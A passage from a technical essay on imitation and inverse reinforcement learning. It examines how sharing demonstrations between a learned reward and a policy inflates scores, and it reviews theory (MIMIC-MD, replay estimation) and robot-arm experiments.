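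Real rewards are seldom linear in a fixed list of features, but some recent ones nearly are. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun et al., 2026) fine-tunes language models by comparing the features of generated text with those of demonstrated text. The reward for an answer is twice the product of its features with the demonstration's features, minus a term for resembling the model's other answers to the same prompt. The demonstration's features serve as the weights, and each prompt typically has only one demonstration.

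Applying $d/n$ with $n = 1$ would be a mistake, however, because the method limits the length of the feature vectors, the second term offsets part of the match, and a single model serving thousands of prompts cannot easily copy the quirks of each demonstration. The researchers also compute the feature-matching loss on 1,000 held-out examples. Qualitatively, the formula still shows that a reward with weights taken directly from individual demonstrations needs this kind of check.

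### Features chosen from the same demonstrations

In the Gaussian example, the 100 features were fixed in advance. In practice, features are often learned from the demonstrations too, so it matters whether the demonstrations are split before or after the features are learned.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate features, all pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. An engineer averages each one over the 50 demonstrations, keeps the 10 with the highest averages, and uses those averages both as reward weights and as the policy's features. The features are unrelated to the task, so the policy's true score is 0.

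Each average is normal with variance $1/50$. The 10 winners are the top 1%, and the top 1% of a standard normal variable lies above $z = 2.326$, where the density is $\varphi(z) = 0.0267$. Its mean square there is

$$\mathbb{E}[Z^2 \mid Z > z] = 1 + \frac{z\,\varphi(z)}{0.01} \approx 7.20$$

Each chosen feature therefore adds $7.20/50 = 0.144$ to the score, and the 10 together give 1.44.

Next, suppose the engineer notices the problem and divides the demonstrations into two halves of 25, one for the reward and one for the policy, but keeps the 10 features. For a single feature, let the half averages be $a$ and $b$, and write $u = (a+b)/2$ and $v = (a-b)/2$. Then

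$$ab = u^2 - v^2$$

Here $u$ is the average over all 50 demonstrations, which the engineer used to choose the features, and $v$ is independent of $u$. So $u^2$ still averages 0.144, while $v^2$ averages its ordinary variance of $1/50 = 0.02$. Each feature contributes $0.144 - 0.02 = 0.124$, and the total is 1.24. Both halves have high averages on these features because the engineer kept the features with high averages over all 50 demonstrations.

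If the engineer splits the data first and chooses the features using only the half that trains the reward, the half that trains the policy averages 0 on every chosen feature, and the expected score is also 0.

| Choice of the 10 features | Expected score, no split | Split after choosing | Split before choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed without looking at the data | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest 10 of 1,000 | 1.44 | 1.24 | 0 |
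| Highest 10 of 100,000 | 3.14 | 2.94 | 0 |

(The calculation treats the candidates as an infinite population. With exactly 1,000 of them, the figures are nearer 1.42 and 1.22.)

A late split removes 0.20 in every row, which is the $d/n$ that 10 features would have produced without selection. It leaves all the inflation that selection added, which grows with the number of candidates. The odd and even scanning runs in the brain-imaging example failed to protect the researchers for the same reason.

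These numbers don't carry over to neural networks, because training internal features isn't the same as keeping 10 items from a list, but the order of operations matters there too. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write stories from 25,000 human examples. They first fine-tune a model on the stories, then start both the policy and the discriminator as copies of it, so all the stories have already shaped the discriminator's features. Reserving half of them for the discriminator at that point would be a late split, and a clean one would have to come before fine-tuning. Their main results don't depend on this, because a separate language model judged the finished stories against human ones on test prompts. The generated stories' win rate rose from 2% to 22%.

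Using separate data for only part of the process can inflate a policy's estimated value more than using the same data throughout. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies policies that treat the $k$ people who seem likely to benefit most. The estimates of a policy's value combine a model's predictions with a correction based on actual outcomes. Fitting the prediction model on separate data, while still choosing the policy on all the data, increased the overestimate in all eight main settings. The policy favours people whose recorded outcomes were lucky. A model fitted to those outcomes absorbs some of the luck, which makes the correction smaller, whereas a model fitted to separate data leaves more of the luck in the correction. Fixing this requires choosing the policy on data that isn't used to evaluate it.

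### Overoptimisation needs no shared demonstrations

Reward overoptimisation looks similar to the inflation caused by reuse. A policy trained against an imperfect reward tends to improve at first, then shifts towards behaviour that the reward scores too highly, so its true performance falls while its score keeps rising. This can happen even if the policy was never trained on demonstrations.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) prove in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that a learned reward can greatly overrate a bad option even in a very small problem, though their theorem concerns preference data, not demonstrations. There are three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second many times, but the expected number of comparisons between the first and the third is only one. Choices are noisy, so a person prefers the third option to the first with probability $1/(1+e)$,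 or 27%. If the two are compared only once and the third option wins, the reward that best fits the data puts it infinitely far ahead of the first.

For a dataset of more than 500 comparisons, the chance that the third option appears exactly once is about 37%. Multiplying by 27% gives roughly 10%, and the theorem guarantees at least 9%. In those cases, the fitted reward's prediction error on new comparisons is arbitrarily large. A corollary shows that a policy that simply maximises this reward picks the third option and earns 0 instead of 1. The policy had access to the comparisons only through the reward, so the failure doesn't depend on seeding and requires only a sparsely covered option and an optimiser.

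The Gaussian example shows how the two problems interact. In the version with separate halves, the reward has weights $\bar x_A$ and the policy cloned from the other half scores 1 on average. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy's features towards $\bar x_A$, which has an expected squared length of $1 + 100/25 = 5$. If the features reach $\bar x_A$, the policy's expected score rises to 5, but its true value still averages 1. The split made the score unbiased at the start of reinforcement learning, but optimisation then inflated it by fitting the policy to the sampling noise in the reward. A reward built from a third set of demonstrations would still give the policy an expected score of 1.

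Fitting the reward to a separate half of the demonstrations therefore protects against inflation from seeding, but the score on that reward stops being independent as soon as the policy trains on it, so judging the final policy requires held-out demonstrations. The gap of 4 that opens during training counts as inflation under the definition used here, because fresh demonstrations would reveal it. Overoptimisation also includes cases they would not reveal, where the reward is wrong in a way that would recur with any sample.

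A recent language-model experiment shows how hard it can be to tell which problem has occurred. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, fine-tuned a small model on 4,000 demonstrations from another language model, GPT-5.1, half addressed to adults and half to children. They then trained a discriminator for each audience on the same demonstrations, using eight features that included length and a helpfulness rating. In one run they froze the discriminators and trained the policy against them. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. On held-out data, a randomly chosen answer from the policy outscored a randomly chosen demonstration about 92% of the time.

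Several details suggest that the policy outscored unseen experts because of overoptimisation rather than reuse, although reuse could also have this effect, since the policy in the Gaussian example outscored them by 3 to 1. A policy that had only copied the quirks of its demonstrations would write answers of about the same length, but this one wrote nearly three times as much. The discriminators were also simple, with 44 terms (eight features, their squares and their products) against about 2,000 demonstrations per audience, so $d/n$ is about 0.02. The formula is only a rough guide for this kind of classifier, but it gives little reason to expect severe inflation from sampling noise. When Wiliński and colleagues kept refitting the discriminators on the policy's latest answers, length stayed near 648 tokens and the problem went away, even though they were still using the same demonstrations.

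Reuse may still have contributed. The runaway length was much worse when the policy was first fine-tuned on those demonstrations. With the frozen reward, the fine-tuned policy's answers beat the original model's in 58% of decided comparisons, compared with 67% for a policy that skipped fine-tuning. One possible reason is that a fine-tuned policy already resembles the demonstrations, so the discriminator has fewer real differences to learn from. Another is that the policy and the reward shared errors from the start. Using separate demonstrations for fine-tuning and for the reward would help distinguish these explanations.

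### A bias that all the demonstrators share

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures they study to random variation in human preferences but allow that bias may also contribute. Splitting the data addresses only the random variation.

Add a bias $b$ to the Gaussian example, so that the expert's average features are $m + b$ while the true reward still has weights $m$. Let $b$ also have squared length 1 and be at right angles to $m$, which makes it a habit that neither helps nor harms. It might be the operators' habit of reaching for the block from the left. The expected scores are now

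$$\text{shared data: } |m+b|^2 + \frac{d}{n} = 4 \qquad \text{separate halves: } |m+b|^2 = 2 \qquad \text{true: } m\cdot(m+b) = 1$$

Splitting removes the 2 points due to sampling noise but leaves the 1 point due to the habit. Both halves contain the same $b$, so a reward built from one half gives the policy points for a habit it learned from the other. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't remove this point either. The shared-data score falls to 2.2 with 500 demonstrations and settles at 2 with an unlimited number. A held-out demonstration by the same operators also scores 2, so the policy correctly appears as good as the expert, but both scores are twice what they should be. The habit would raise the scores even if it were harmful.

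Splitting the demonstrations by person can reduce the inflation caused by individual habits. If one operator's recordings train the reward and another's train the policy, and the two operators' habits are unrelated, the overlap between the habits averages zero and the expected score returns to 1. But no split removes a habit that everyone has. The 4,000 demonstrations from GPT-5.1 are an extreme case because they all came from one model, so any split would leave its habits on both sides.

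The reward model can introduce shared errors even when the demonstrators have none. The best evidence for this concerns decisions about whom to treat and how, so it applies to demonstrations only by analogy. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) considers a treatment whose benefit rises steadily with the dose, then drops sharply to zero just before the maximum dose. If the benefit peaks at 1 when the dose is 99% of the maximum, a straight line fitted through the origin has a mean squared error of only about 0.003. But choosing the dose with the highest predicted benefit means choosing the maximum, where the line predicts a benefit of 0.995 and the true benefit is 0. A second line fitted to a separate large sample would be almost identical, so using it to check the prediction would not reveal the error.

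They show that regularisation, which pulls a model towards simpler answers to prevent overfitting, can have the same effect. The pull is always in the same direction, so two models trained on separate data make similar mistakes wherever the data are sparse. They simulated placing refugees in cities, with a job market in which no placement policy could raise employment. Evaluating policies with fitted models still produced apparent gains of about 60%.

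Two reward models with the same architecture and features could agree because they make the same mistake. Their agreement would then be good evidence that a high score isn't due to sampling noise, but much weaker evidence that the policy does the task well. In the refugee case, Bastani and colleagues recommend relying on recorded outcomes for people whose actual placement matched the proposed one. This works because the outcomes don't come from the model. The equivalent for the robot is to check whether it lifts the block.

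## Does the theory of imitation learning say that demonstrations should be split?

Theorists of imitation learning mostly study how much less reward a policy earns than the expert it imitates, and seldom how inflated its score is. Their results therefore help answer whether splitting the demonstrations would improve the policy, in addition to making its score more accurate.

The usual setting is simple enough for exact results. A task has $K$ states and lasts $T$ steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. The learner has $n$ demonstrations from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, but it never observes the rewards. The learner's error is the expert's average total reward minus its own.

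### Copying a lopsided sample

One large family of methods looks for a policy whose average behaviour matches that of the demonstrations:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{f}\ \big(\mathbb{E}_{D}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]\big)$$

Here $f$ is a candidate reward. The inner step finds the reward on which the demonstrations outscore the policy by the most, and the outer step changes the policy to close that gap. Theorists call this moment matching. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) places GAIL, a standard method that uses a discriminator, in this family.

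A policy that matches every average in an unlimited set of demonstrations is as good as the expert. But when there are only a few demonstrations, the averages also reflect chance events, which the policy may have to reproduce to match them. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, give the example of an expert whose few recorded flights happen to include an unlikely one through some trees. A learner that matches the recordings will fly through the trees too often.

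The two-state example shows how this happens. The expert always takes the same one of two available actions, and that action leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In the version used for the proof, only the first action matters, because the learner then stays in the state it reaches. Every later step gives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2.

Suppose that half of all attempts start in each of two states, and that the wrong action always leads to state 2. A learner that copied the expert would end in the two states equally often. Now suppose that, of 100 demonstrations, 45 end in state 1 and 55 in state 2. An imbalance at least this large towards state 2 would occur by chance about 18% of the time. A learner that matches these numbers has to take the wrong action in a fifth of the attempts that start in state 2.

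It would do so because the wrong action can reduce the total mismatch with the demonstrations. The mismatch at each step is the sum of the differences between the learner's probability for each state and action and their share of the demonstrations. The wrong action adds 0.2 at the first step, because a tenth of all attempts include an action that nobody demonstrated and omit the one that everybody did. It removes 0.1 at every later step, so it reduces the total whenever more than two steps follow. This fits the theorem of Swamy and colleagues, which applies to tasks of four steps or more.

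In a 100-step task, the expert earns 49.5 on average and this learner earns about 44.6. A cloned policy would earn 49.5, because the demonstrations show the right action in both states.

The learner still matches the demonstrations better than the expert's own policy does. At each later step, the learner's mismatch is 0 and the expert's is 0.1. Against 100 new demonstrations, the learner's mismatch would average about 0.12 and the expert's about 0.08. The match to the original demonstrations therefore overstates how well the learner imitates the expert, and in this case pursuing that match also made the policy worse.

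An imbalance of this kind shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations $n$, and the error it causes adds up over the $T$ steps of the task. Swamy and colleagues prove that in such a task, the error of plain matching is, with constant probability, at least of order $T/\sqrt{n}$.

Matching does better in other tasks. In a second example from the same paper, the expert's action can lead to many states, and cloning has no information about what to do in those that never appear in the demonstrations. Matching correctly picks the action that leads back to demonstrated states. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) analyses a task where any action other than the expert's leads to a bad state. In its proof, the expert's action is the only optimal choice for a matching learner in the good states at the second-to-last step. Chance imbalances in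 the demonstrations are most harmful when a wrong action happens to reproduce them.

### Copying and matching together

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* introduced MIMIC-MD, an algorithm that copies the expert where it can and uses matching only for the rest. It needs to know how the environment responds to every action, for example from an exact simulator. It works as follows:

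1. Shuffle the demonstrations and divide them into two equal halves, $D_1$ and $D_2$.
2. Consider only policies that take the expert's action in every state that appears in $D_1$ at the same step.
3. Use $D_2$ to estimate how often the expert leaves the states in $D_1$, and what the expert does from then on.
4. Choose the policy from step 2 whose behaviour after leaving those states is closest to the estimates from step 3.

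Let $U_t$ be the event that an attempt has, by step $t$, reached a state that $D_1$ does not contain at that step. Step 4 then solves

$$\min_{\pi\ \text{copies}\ D_1}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s,a}\Big|\Pr_{\pi}[U_t,\,s_t=s,\,a_t=a] - \widehat{\Pr}_{D_2}[U_t,\,s_t=s,\,a_t=a]\Big|$$

The first term comes from the simulator, which gives the exact probability for any candidate policy. The second is a share of the demonstrations in $D_2$. The learner cannot calculate the expert's true probability, because it does not know what the expert does in states missing from $D_1$.

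While an attempt stays within the states in $D_1$, every candidate policy gets the same reward as the expert. All the error comes from attempts that leave those states, so the matching step only has to match the expert on those attempts. Rajaraman and colleagues compare this to getting a car back on the road after it has left it, which requires knowing how the car responds. They also showed that the optimisation is a linear programme, which a computer can solve efficiently.

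MIMIC-MD nearly gives the policy and the reward separate demonstrations. The policy copies $D_1$, and the algorithm uses $D_2$ to judge what the policy does elsewhere. But the algorithm also fits the policy to $D_2$, so neither half can serve as an independent test of the finished policy.

### What happens without a second half

In the simplest case, each demonstration is a single step. If there are 100 equally likely states and $D_1$ has 50 demonstrations, any particular state is missing from $D_1$ with probability $0.99^{50}$, or 0.605. On average, the expert's next demonstration has a 60.5% chance of falling in a state that $D_1$ does not cover. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

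Each demonstration in $D_2$ has exactly that chance of being in a state that $D_1$ does not contain, so the share of $D_2$ in such states is an unbiased estimate of it. With 50 demonstrations in $D_2$, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The same calculation on $D_1$ gives 0 whatever its size, because every demonstration in $D_1$ is in a state that $D_1$ contains. The error in that 0 shrinks as $D_1$ grows, and with 500 demonstrations in $D_1$ the true figure is only 0.7%.

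Testing a cloned policy on its own demonstrations inflates its score. Measured by the share of the expert's situations for which it has learned the right action, the policy scores 100% on those demonstrations and 39.5% on fresh ones.

If the same demonstrations defined the known states and supplied the estimates, MIMIC-MD would reduce to cloning with an arbitrary choice in unfamiliar states. Every estimate in the objective would be 0, so the objective would add up, over the steps, the probability that an attempt has left the known states. All the candidate policies copy the expert until they leave, so they all leave with the same probability, and the objective would be equal for all of them.

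Even here, splitting leaves more situations unfamiliar to the learner: 60.5%, compared with 36.6% if it copied all 100 demonstrations. MIMIC-MD also does not require the policy to copy the actions in $D_2$. When a state appears only in $D_2$, the learner uses the expert's action there only as part of a frequency to match.

### Replay estimation

MIMIC-MD relies on meeting the same states again, but a robot arm with continuous joint angles almost never repeats a state exactly. Swamy and colleagues generalise it with replay estimation, which replaces the list of known states with a degree of confidence for each state.

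The method again divides the demonstrations into $D_1$ and $D_2$. It clones a policy from $D_1$ and also trains a function $M(s,t)$, between 0 and 1, that is high where the cloned policy probably agrees with the expert. It then runs the cloned policy many times in a simulator. Each simulated attempt has a weight $W_t$, the product of the confidence values up to step $t$, so one unfamiliar state reduces the weight of everything after it. The expert's average for any candidate reward $f$ is then estimated as

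$$\hat E(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{replay}}\Big[\frac1T\sum_t f_t\, W_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_2}\Big[\frac1T\sum_t f_t\,(1-W_t)\Big]$$

The first part uses simulated attempts wherever the cloned policy is reliable, and the second uses real demonstrations from $D_2$ for everything else. The learner then looks for a policy that matches the resulting averages instead of the raw ones.

In the two-state example, the demonstrations show the right action in both states, so confidence is 1 and the second part vanishes. Thousands of simulated attempts reach the two states almost equally often, so the 45–55 imbalance disappears and there is no longer a reason to take the wrong action.

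The second half has the same purpose as in MIMIC-MD. In practice, Swamy and colleagues measure confidence by, for example, how much several cloned policies disagree about what to do. Such policies tend to agree on the demonstrations that trained them, even if they disagree on new ones. Using $D_1$ in the second part of the estimate would therefore probably understate how often the expert reaches unfamiliar situations. This is a milder form of the error that gave 0 in the 100-state example.

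Replay estimation outperformed plain matching on simulated walking and hopping robots with added noise. This supports the combined estimate but does not show how much the split contributed.

### How much the combination gains

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bounds on the error are:

$$\text{cloning: } \frac{KT^2}{n} \qquad \text{matching: } T\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}} \qquad \text{MIMIC-MD: } \min\Big\{T\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}},\ \frac{KT^{3/2}}{n}\Big\}$$

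The cloning bound is the classic $T^2\epsilon$ bound with the error rate $\epsilon$ set to the missing mass, which is at most about $K/n$ at each step. The chance of having met an unseen state by step $t$ is then at most about $Kt/n$.

Matching has to estimate how the expert's time is divided among $K$ states, with an error of about $\sqrt{K/n}$ at each of $T$ steps. MIMIC-MD makes the same kind of estimate, but only for the share $Kt/n$ of attempts that have left the known states. This reduces the error at step $t$ to

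$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{Kt}{n}} = \frac{K\sqrt t}{n}$$

and adding these up gives a total of about $KT^{3/2}/n$.

For 10 states and 100 steps, where the most anyone can earn is 100, the bounds are:

| Demonstrations | Cloning | Matching | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Matching has a better guarantee than cloning when demonstrations are scarce, but a worse one when they are plentiful. MIMIC-MD's guarantee is at least as good as both in every row of the table. Swamy and colleagues show that its bound is the matching bound multiplied by $\sqrt{\text{cloning bound}/T}$. With 10,000 demonstrations, that is $3.2 \times \sqrt{10/100} = 1$.

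The constants change this comparison for tasks of moderate length. In the proofs in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, the constant is 4/9 for cloning and 16/3 for MIMIC-MD. With 10,000 demonstrations, the guarantees become 4.4 for cloning and 5.3 for MIMIC-MD, so cloning's is slightly better. MIMIC-MD has the better guarantee only in tasks longer than 144 steps. These are worst-case limits, not predictions, and tighter proofs could change the order.

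Splitting the demonstrations doubles the constant in MIMIC-MD's error bound. Halving the set that the policy copies doubles the bound on the missing mass, and halving the set used for estimation doubles the variance. The error bound scales with the square root of their product. Using every demonstration for both purposes would halve this bound if it could be done without introducing bias. By comparison, combining copying with matching improves on cloning by a factor of $\sqrt T$, apart from constants, and this gain keeps growing as tasks get longer.

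The $KT^{3/2}/n$ rate is close to the best possible. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that every algorithm, even one that knows the dynamics, has an error of at least order $T^{3/2}/n$ on some task with three or more states. Without knowing the dynamics, no algorithm can improve on $KT^2/n$ in the worst case, however it divides the demonstrations. The proof uses tasks in which one wrong action leads permanently to a state with no reward, and the learner can only guess which action is right in states that were never demonstrated.

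These worst cases allow the expert's rule to change at every step, so seeing what the expert does in a state at step 3 doesn't help predict what it does there at step 4. Real experts are usually more consistent. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that cloning needs no more demonstrations for longer tasks if the expert's rule stays the same and rewards are sparse. MIMIC-MD may therefore have a much smaller advantage over cloning in such tasks.

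The fast rate also depends on an expert who always takes the same action in a given situation, because a single observation then reveals the right action. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists lower bounds by Foster and colleagues for both consistent and varying experts. Halving the error takes about twice as many demonstrations when the expert is consistent, but about four times as many when the expert's choices vary, as human demonstrators' choices usually do.

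### Whether the split is necessary

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* remarks that data splitting "may not be necessary". It also conjectures that plain matching cannot achieve the MIMIC-MD rate, because matching may choose a different action in a state where the demonstrations show the right one. The two-state theorem of 2022 confirmed that conjecture but left open whether splitting is necessary.

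It also showed that the two methods have to be combined within one policy. If a coin toss decides whether the learner faces a task that is hard for cloning or one that is hard for matching, training a policy with each method and keeping the better one is still suboptimal.

One special case needs no split. Rajaraman and colleagues consider a task with four states, where only one state offers a choice between actions, red or blue. The expert may choose differently at different steps. Their learner plays red with the same overall frequency as the expert in the demonstrations. It therefore uses the same recordings to learn the expert's choices and to decide how much weight each one gets. Averaged over possible datasets, the learner reaches the rewarding state at the final step as often as the expert, with an error of order $1/n$. The proof uses a random number of demonstrations, about half the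 total, but only to simplify the probabilities. Their guarantee for total reward also assumes that the expert's policy is optimal for the true reward.

The 100-state example suggests another way to avoid a fixed split, which is to count how many of all 100 demonstrations are in a state that none of the other 99 shares. On average, 37.0% are, which is very close to the true missing mass of 36.6%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, and it uses every demonstration but checks each one only against the others. The example requires only that no demonstration help decide whether its own state counts as familiar, and permanent halves are the simplest way to ensure that. A version of MIMIC-MD built on this idea would need its own proof, because the estimates would no longer be independent of the policies under consideration.

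Later research has mostly gone in other directions. In 2023, *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, built on MIMIC-MD to handle the case where the learner has to discover the dynamics by practising. The number of demonstrations needed scales in the same way as for MIMIC-MD, and the method needs no exact simulator, but it requires many practice attempts.

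*Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, by Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, uses the same expert samples both to update the reward and to choose the states from which the policy starts practising. One of its bounds assumes unlimited expert data, so the remaining errors come from imperfect optimisation, a limited range of policies and a finite number of training rounds. This bound cannot show any harm from reuse, because with unlimited data there is no sampling noise for the reward and the policy to share.

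*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies a limitation that splitting the demonstrations could not fix. Some learners can represent how valuable each action is to the expert but not necessarily the expert's policy. An important class of these learners can fail to match the expert even with infinitely many recorded demonstrations. The paper's remedy is to ask the expert what to do in situations that the learner itself reaches.

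It still seems to be an open question whether MIMIC-MD could keep its guarantee without splitting the demonstrations. Proving that it could would not settle the case of a neural discriminator, because these theorems assume either a countable set of states or strong conditions on how well cloning recovers the expert's policy.

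## What signs of the problem have appeared in robot and control experiments?

In the Gaussian example, a policy's score was too high because the reward and the policy had learned the same quirks from the demonstrations. Robot and control experiments provide good evidence that rewards learn such quirks, and some evidence that policies do. Researchers have paid much less attention to whether the two learn the same quirks. Most experiments measured how well the policy did its task, not how much its score overstated its performance, and nearly all varied something other than whether the reward and the policy shared demonstrations.

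### A discriminator that memorised the layout

The best-documented case is a 2019 study of simulated robot arms by Żołna and colleagues, which used the same 100 human demonstrations to train the discriminator and also put them in the policy's replay buffer. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block with a blue and a green block nearby. The extra blocks were irrelevant, and a cloned policy did about as well with them as without. But the standard discriminator scored the demonstrations it had trained on close to 1 and the 25 held-out ones below 0.5, which means it misclassified the held-out human demonstrations as the policy's behavior.

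The reward model had reached perfect accuracy in training by memorising where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. A person lifting the block could therefore earn several times more reward in a starting layout from the demonstrations than in a new one.

To test this explanation, the researchers started the policy's training attempts with the blocks in positions taken from the demonstrations, so the layout no longer revealed whether a person or the policy was in control. They still evaluated the policy on ordinary starting positions, and it did much better than before.

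This test shows what the discriminator had memorised, but not whether sharing the demonstrations did harm, because the policy trained on all 100 demonstrations in both versions. If anything, the test increased the sharing, since the policy now also trained from the demonstrations' starting positions. The more likely cause is that the sample was small enough to memorise. Consistent with this, a discriminator built on fixed random features, which make memorising harder, performed reasonably well with the extra blocks.

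The memorised layouts inflated the demonstrations' scores but probably not the policy's. A policy can't choose where the blocks start, so it could not raise its own reward this way. Instead, the reward became uninformative and the policy learned badly. The replay buffer may have made this worse by giving high rewards to demonstrations the discriminator had already seen. Filling the buffer with a separate set of demonstrations might not have helped, because this discriminator would have scored those below 0.5 as well.

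The remedy was to change what the discriminator could learn. The first 10 frames of any attempt show almost nothing of the task, so a discriminator that can tell a person's early frames from the policy's must be using irrelevant details. Let $G$ be the usual discriminator objective. The constrained version is

$$\max_C\ G(\text{demonstrations, policy}) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy on early frames} \ge \tfrac12\big]\ G(\text{early frames of each})$$

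The second term applies only when the discriminator does at least as well as guessing on the early frames, and it trains the discriminator to stop using whatever information lets it do so. With this constraint, scores for training and held-out demonstrations stayed close, and the policy outperformed the human demonstrators on the task with extra blocks.

Data augmentation also affected the results. The researchers randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured the images, added noise, and sometimes hid one camera's view. Both discriminators also used the early restarts described above. The figures below are the best average reward in the first 12 hours of training, out of a maximum of 200.

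| | Lifting, augmented | Lifting, not augmented | Extra blocks, augmented | Extra blocks, not augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard discriminator | about 165 | about 115 | about 30 | about 5 |
| Constrained discriminator | about 155 | about 165 | about 180 | about 10 |

Neither remedy was enough on its own when the extra blocks were present. Augmentation masks many accidental details but not the layout, because a discriminator needs the blocks' positions to judge a lift.

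Held-out demonstrations would not reveal every fault of this kind. In another experiment, the gripper's colour differed between the demonstrations and the policy's attempts, and policies trained with the standard discriminator got worse. New demonstrations with the same gripper would also have differed in colour from the attempts, so they could have scored just as highly as the old ones. The constraint helped here because the gripper is visible in the early frames.

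### A reward that has memorised everything

Żołna and colleagues also tried the extreme case, in which every demonstration frame gets a fixed reward of 1 and every frame from the policy gets 0. On plain lifting, the policy eventually earned about half as much true reward as one trained with the constrained discriminator. With the extra blocks, it averaged less than 5 out of 200.

Żołna and colleagues used the same idea as a baseline in their 2020 work on learning from stored recordings. Their flat reward gives 1 to every step of a demonstration and 0 to every step of an unlabelled recording. These values also minimise the reward model's training loss, so the researchers describe the flat reward as emulating a fully overfitted model. The table shows the true reward that policies earned on two tasks with 400 steps per attempt.

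| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Flat reward | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward, general regularisation only | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward, full method | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |
| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |

General regularisation here means data augmentation and the split of the unlabelled recordings described earlier. The full method also estimates how much successes among the unlabelled recordings contribute to the penalty on unlabelled data, and subtracts that amount.

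On the sliding task, training with the flat reward achieved 19% of what training with the true reward did, much worse than cloning the demonstrations. On the stacking task, it achieved 69% and beat cloning. The harm from total memorisation therefore varied a lot between the tasks, even though they had similar numbers of demonstrations (189 and 298).

The researchers drew these demonstrations from 8,000 logged episodes per task rather than recording humans for the purpose. They used the true reward to find the successful episodes and gave each a 1 in 16 chance of becoming a demonstration. About 15 of every 16 successes therefore ended up in the unlabelled set, where the flat reward gave them 0. Much of the damage probably came from penalising this good behaviour. The policy trained on the same demonstrations under every reward in the table, so the comparison shows how a memorising reward can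 harm a policy but does not isolate the effect of sharing demonstrations between the reward and the policy.

Having few demonstrations didn't always hurt performance either. On a set of simulated control tasks, the full method kept its performance when the researchers used only a tenth of the successful episodes as demonstrations, often fewer than 10. The unlabelled recordings may have made up for the shortage.

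### Rewards that fail in new situations

A reward can also fit its demonstrations well but give poor guidance elsewhere. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with a simulated arm that had to move its hand to within 10 centimetres of a target. They learned rewards from 100 demonstrations with targets in a cube 20 centimetres wide, then used those rewards to train new policies from scratch with targets drawn from larger cubes.

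One reward came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a standard method based on a discriminator. BC-IRL, the researchers' own method, learns a reward from its effect on a policy. The policy takes a training step on the current reward, and the algorithm measures how far the policy's actions then are from the demonstrated ones. It works backwards through that training step to find how to change the reward to bring the actions closer.

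| Width of the target cube | 25 cm | 40 cm | 55 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on the AIRL reward | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| New policy trained on the BC-IRL reward | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Cloned policy, no further training | 86% | 56% | 35% |

On the original targets, the AIRL reward led to 96% success and the BC-IRL reward to 100%. The AIRL reward failed only on targets far from the demonstrations. In the largest cube of targets, of which the original cube fills just 5%, training a new policy on the AIRL reward was no better than using the cloned policy unchanged.

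A simpler task, in which a point moves to a goal in the plane, suggests why. From four demonstrations, AIRL learned high rewards along the demonstrated paths and low rewards everywhere else. Policies starting elsewhere ended an average of 0.53 from the goal with AIRL and 0.04 with BC-IRL, although the AIRL figure varied greatly between runs. With three times as much training, AIRL's distance fell to 0.08. AIRL's reward peaked near the goal but gave little indication of how to get there.

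Szot and colleagues call this overfitting, but it is not inflation as defined here. Another 100 demonstrations with targets in the same small cube would probably have scored well too, so they would not have revealed the error. Policy seeding can't explain it either, because the test policies started from scratch. Both methods used the same number of demonstrations, so the difference in generalisation came from how each turned them into a reward. BC-IRL uses the demonstrations to judge the policy throughout reward learning, and its reward generalised better.

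Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a different cause of overfitting. In inverse reinforcement learning, the discount factor $\gamma$ controls how far ahead a policy plans, because a reward one step later counts only $\gamma$ times as much. A factor of 0.99 corresponds to planning about 100 steps ahead, and 0.9 to about 10. They show that, under a condition on the rewards, a longer horizon allows more policies to be optimal for some reward. When there are few demonstrations, this gives the algorithm more ways to overfit them.

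Suppose the expert's true factor is $\gamma_0$ and the learner has $N$ demonstrated pairs of situation and action. Let $|S|$ be the number of situations, $|\Pi_\gamma|$ the number of possible optimal policies and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward per step. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's loss relative to the expert is at most

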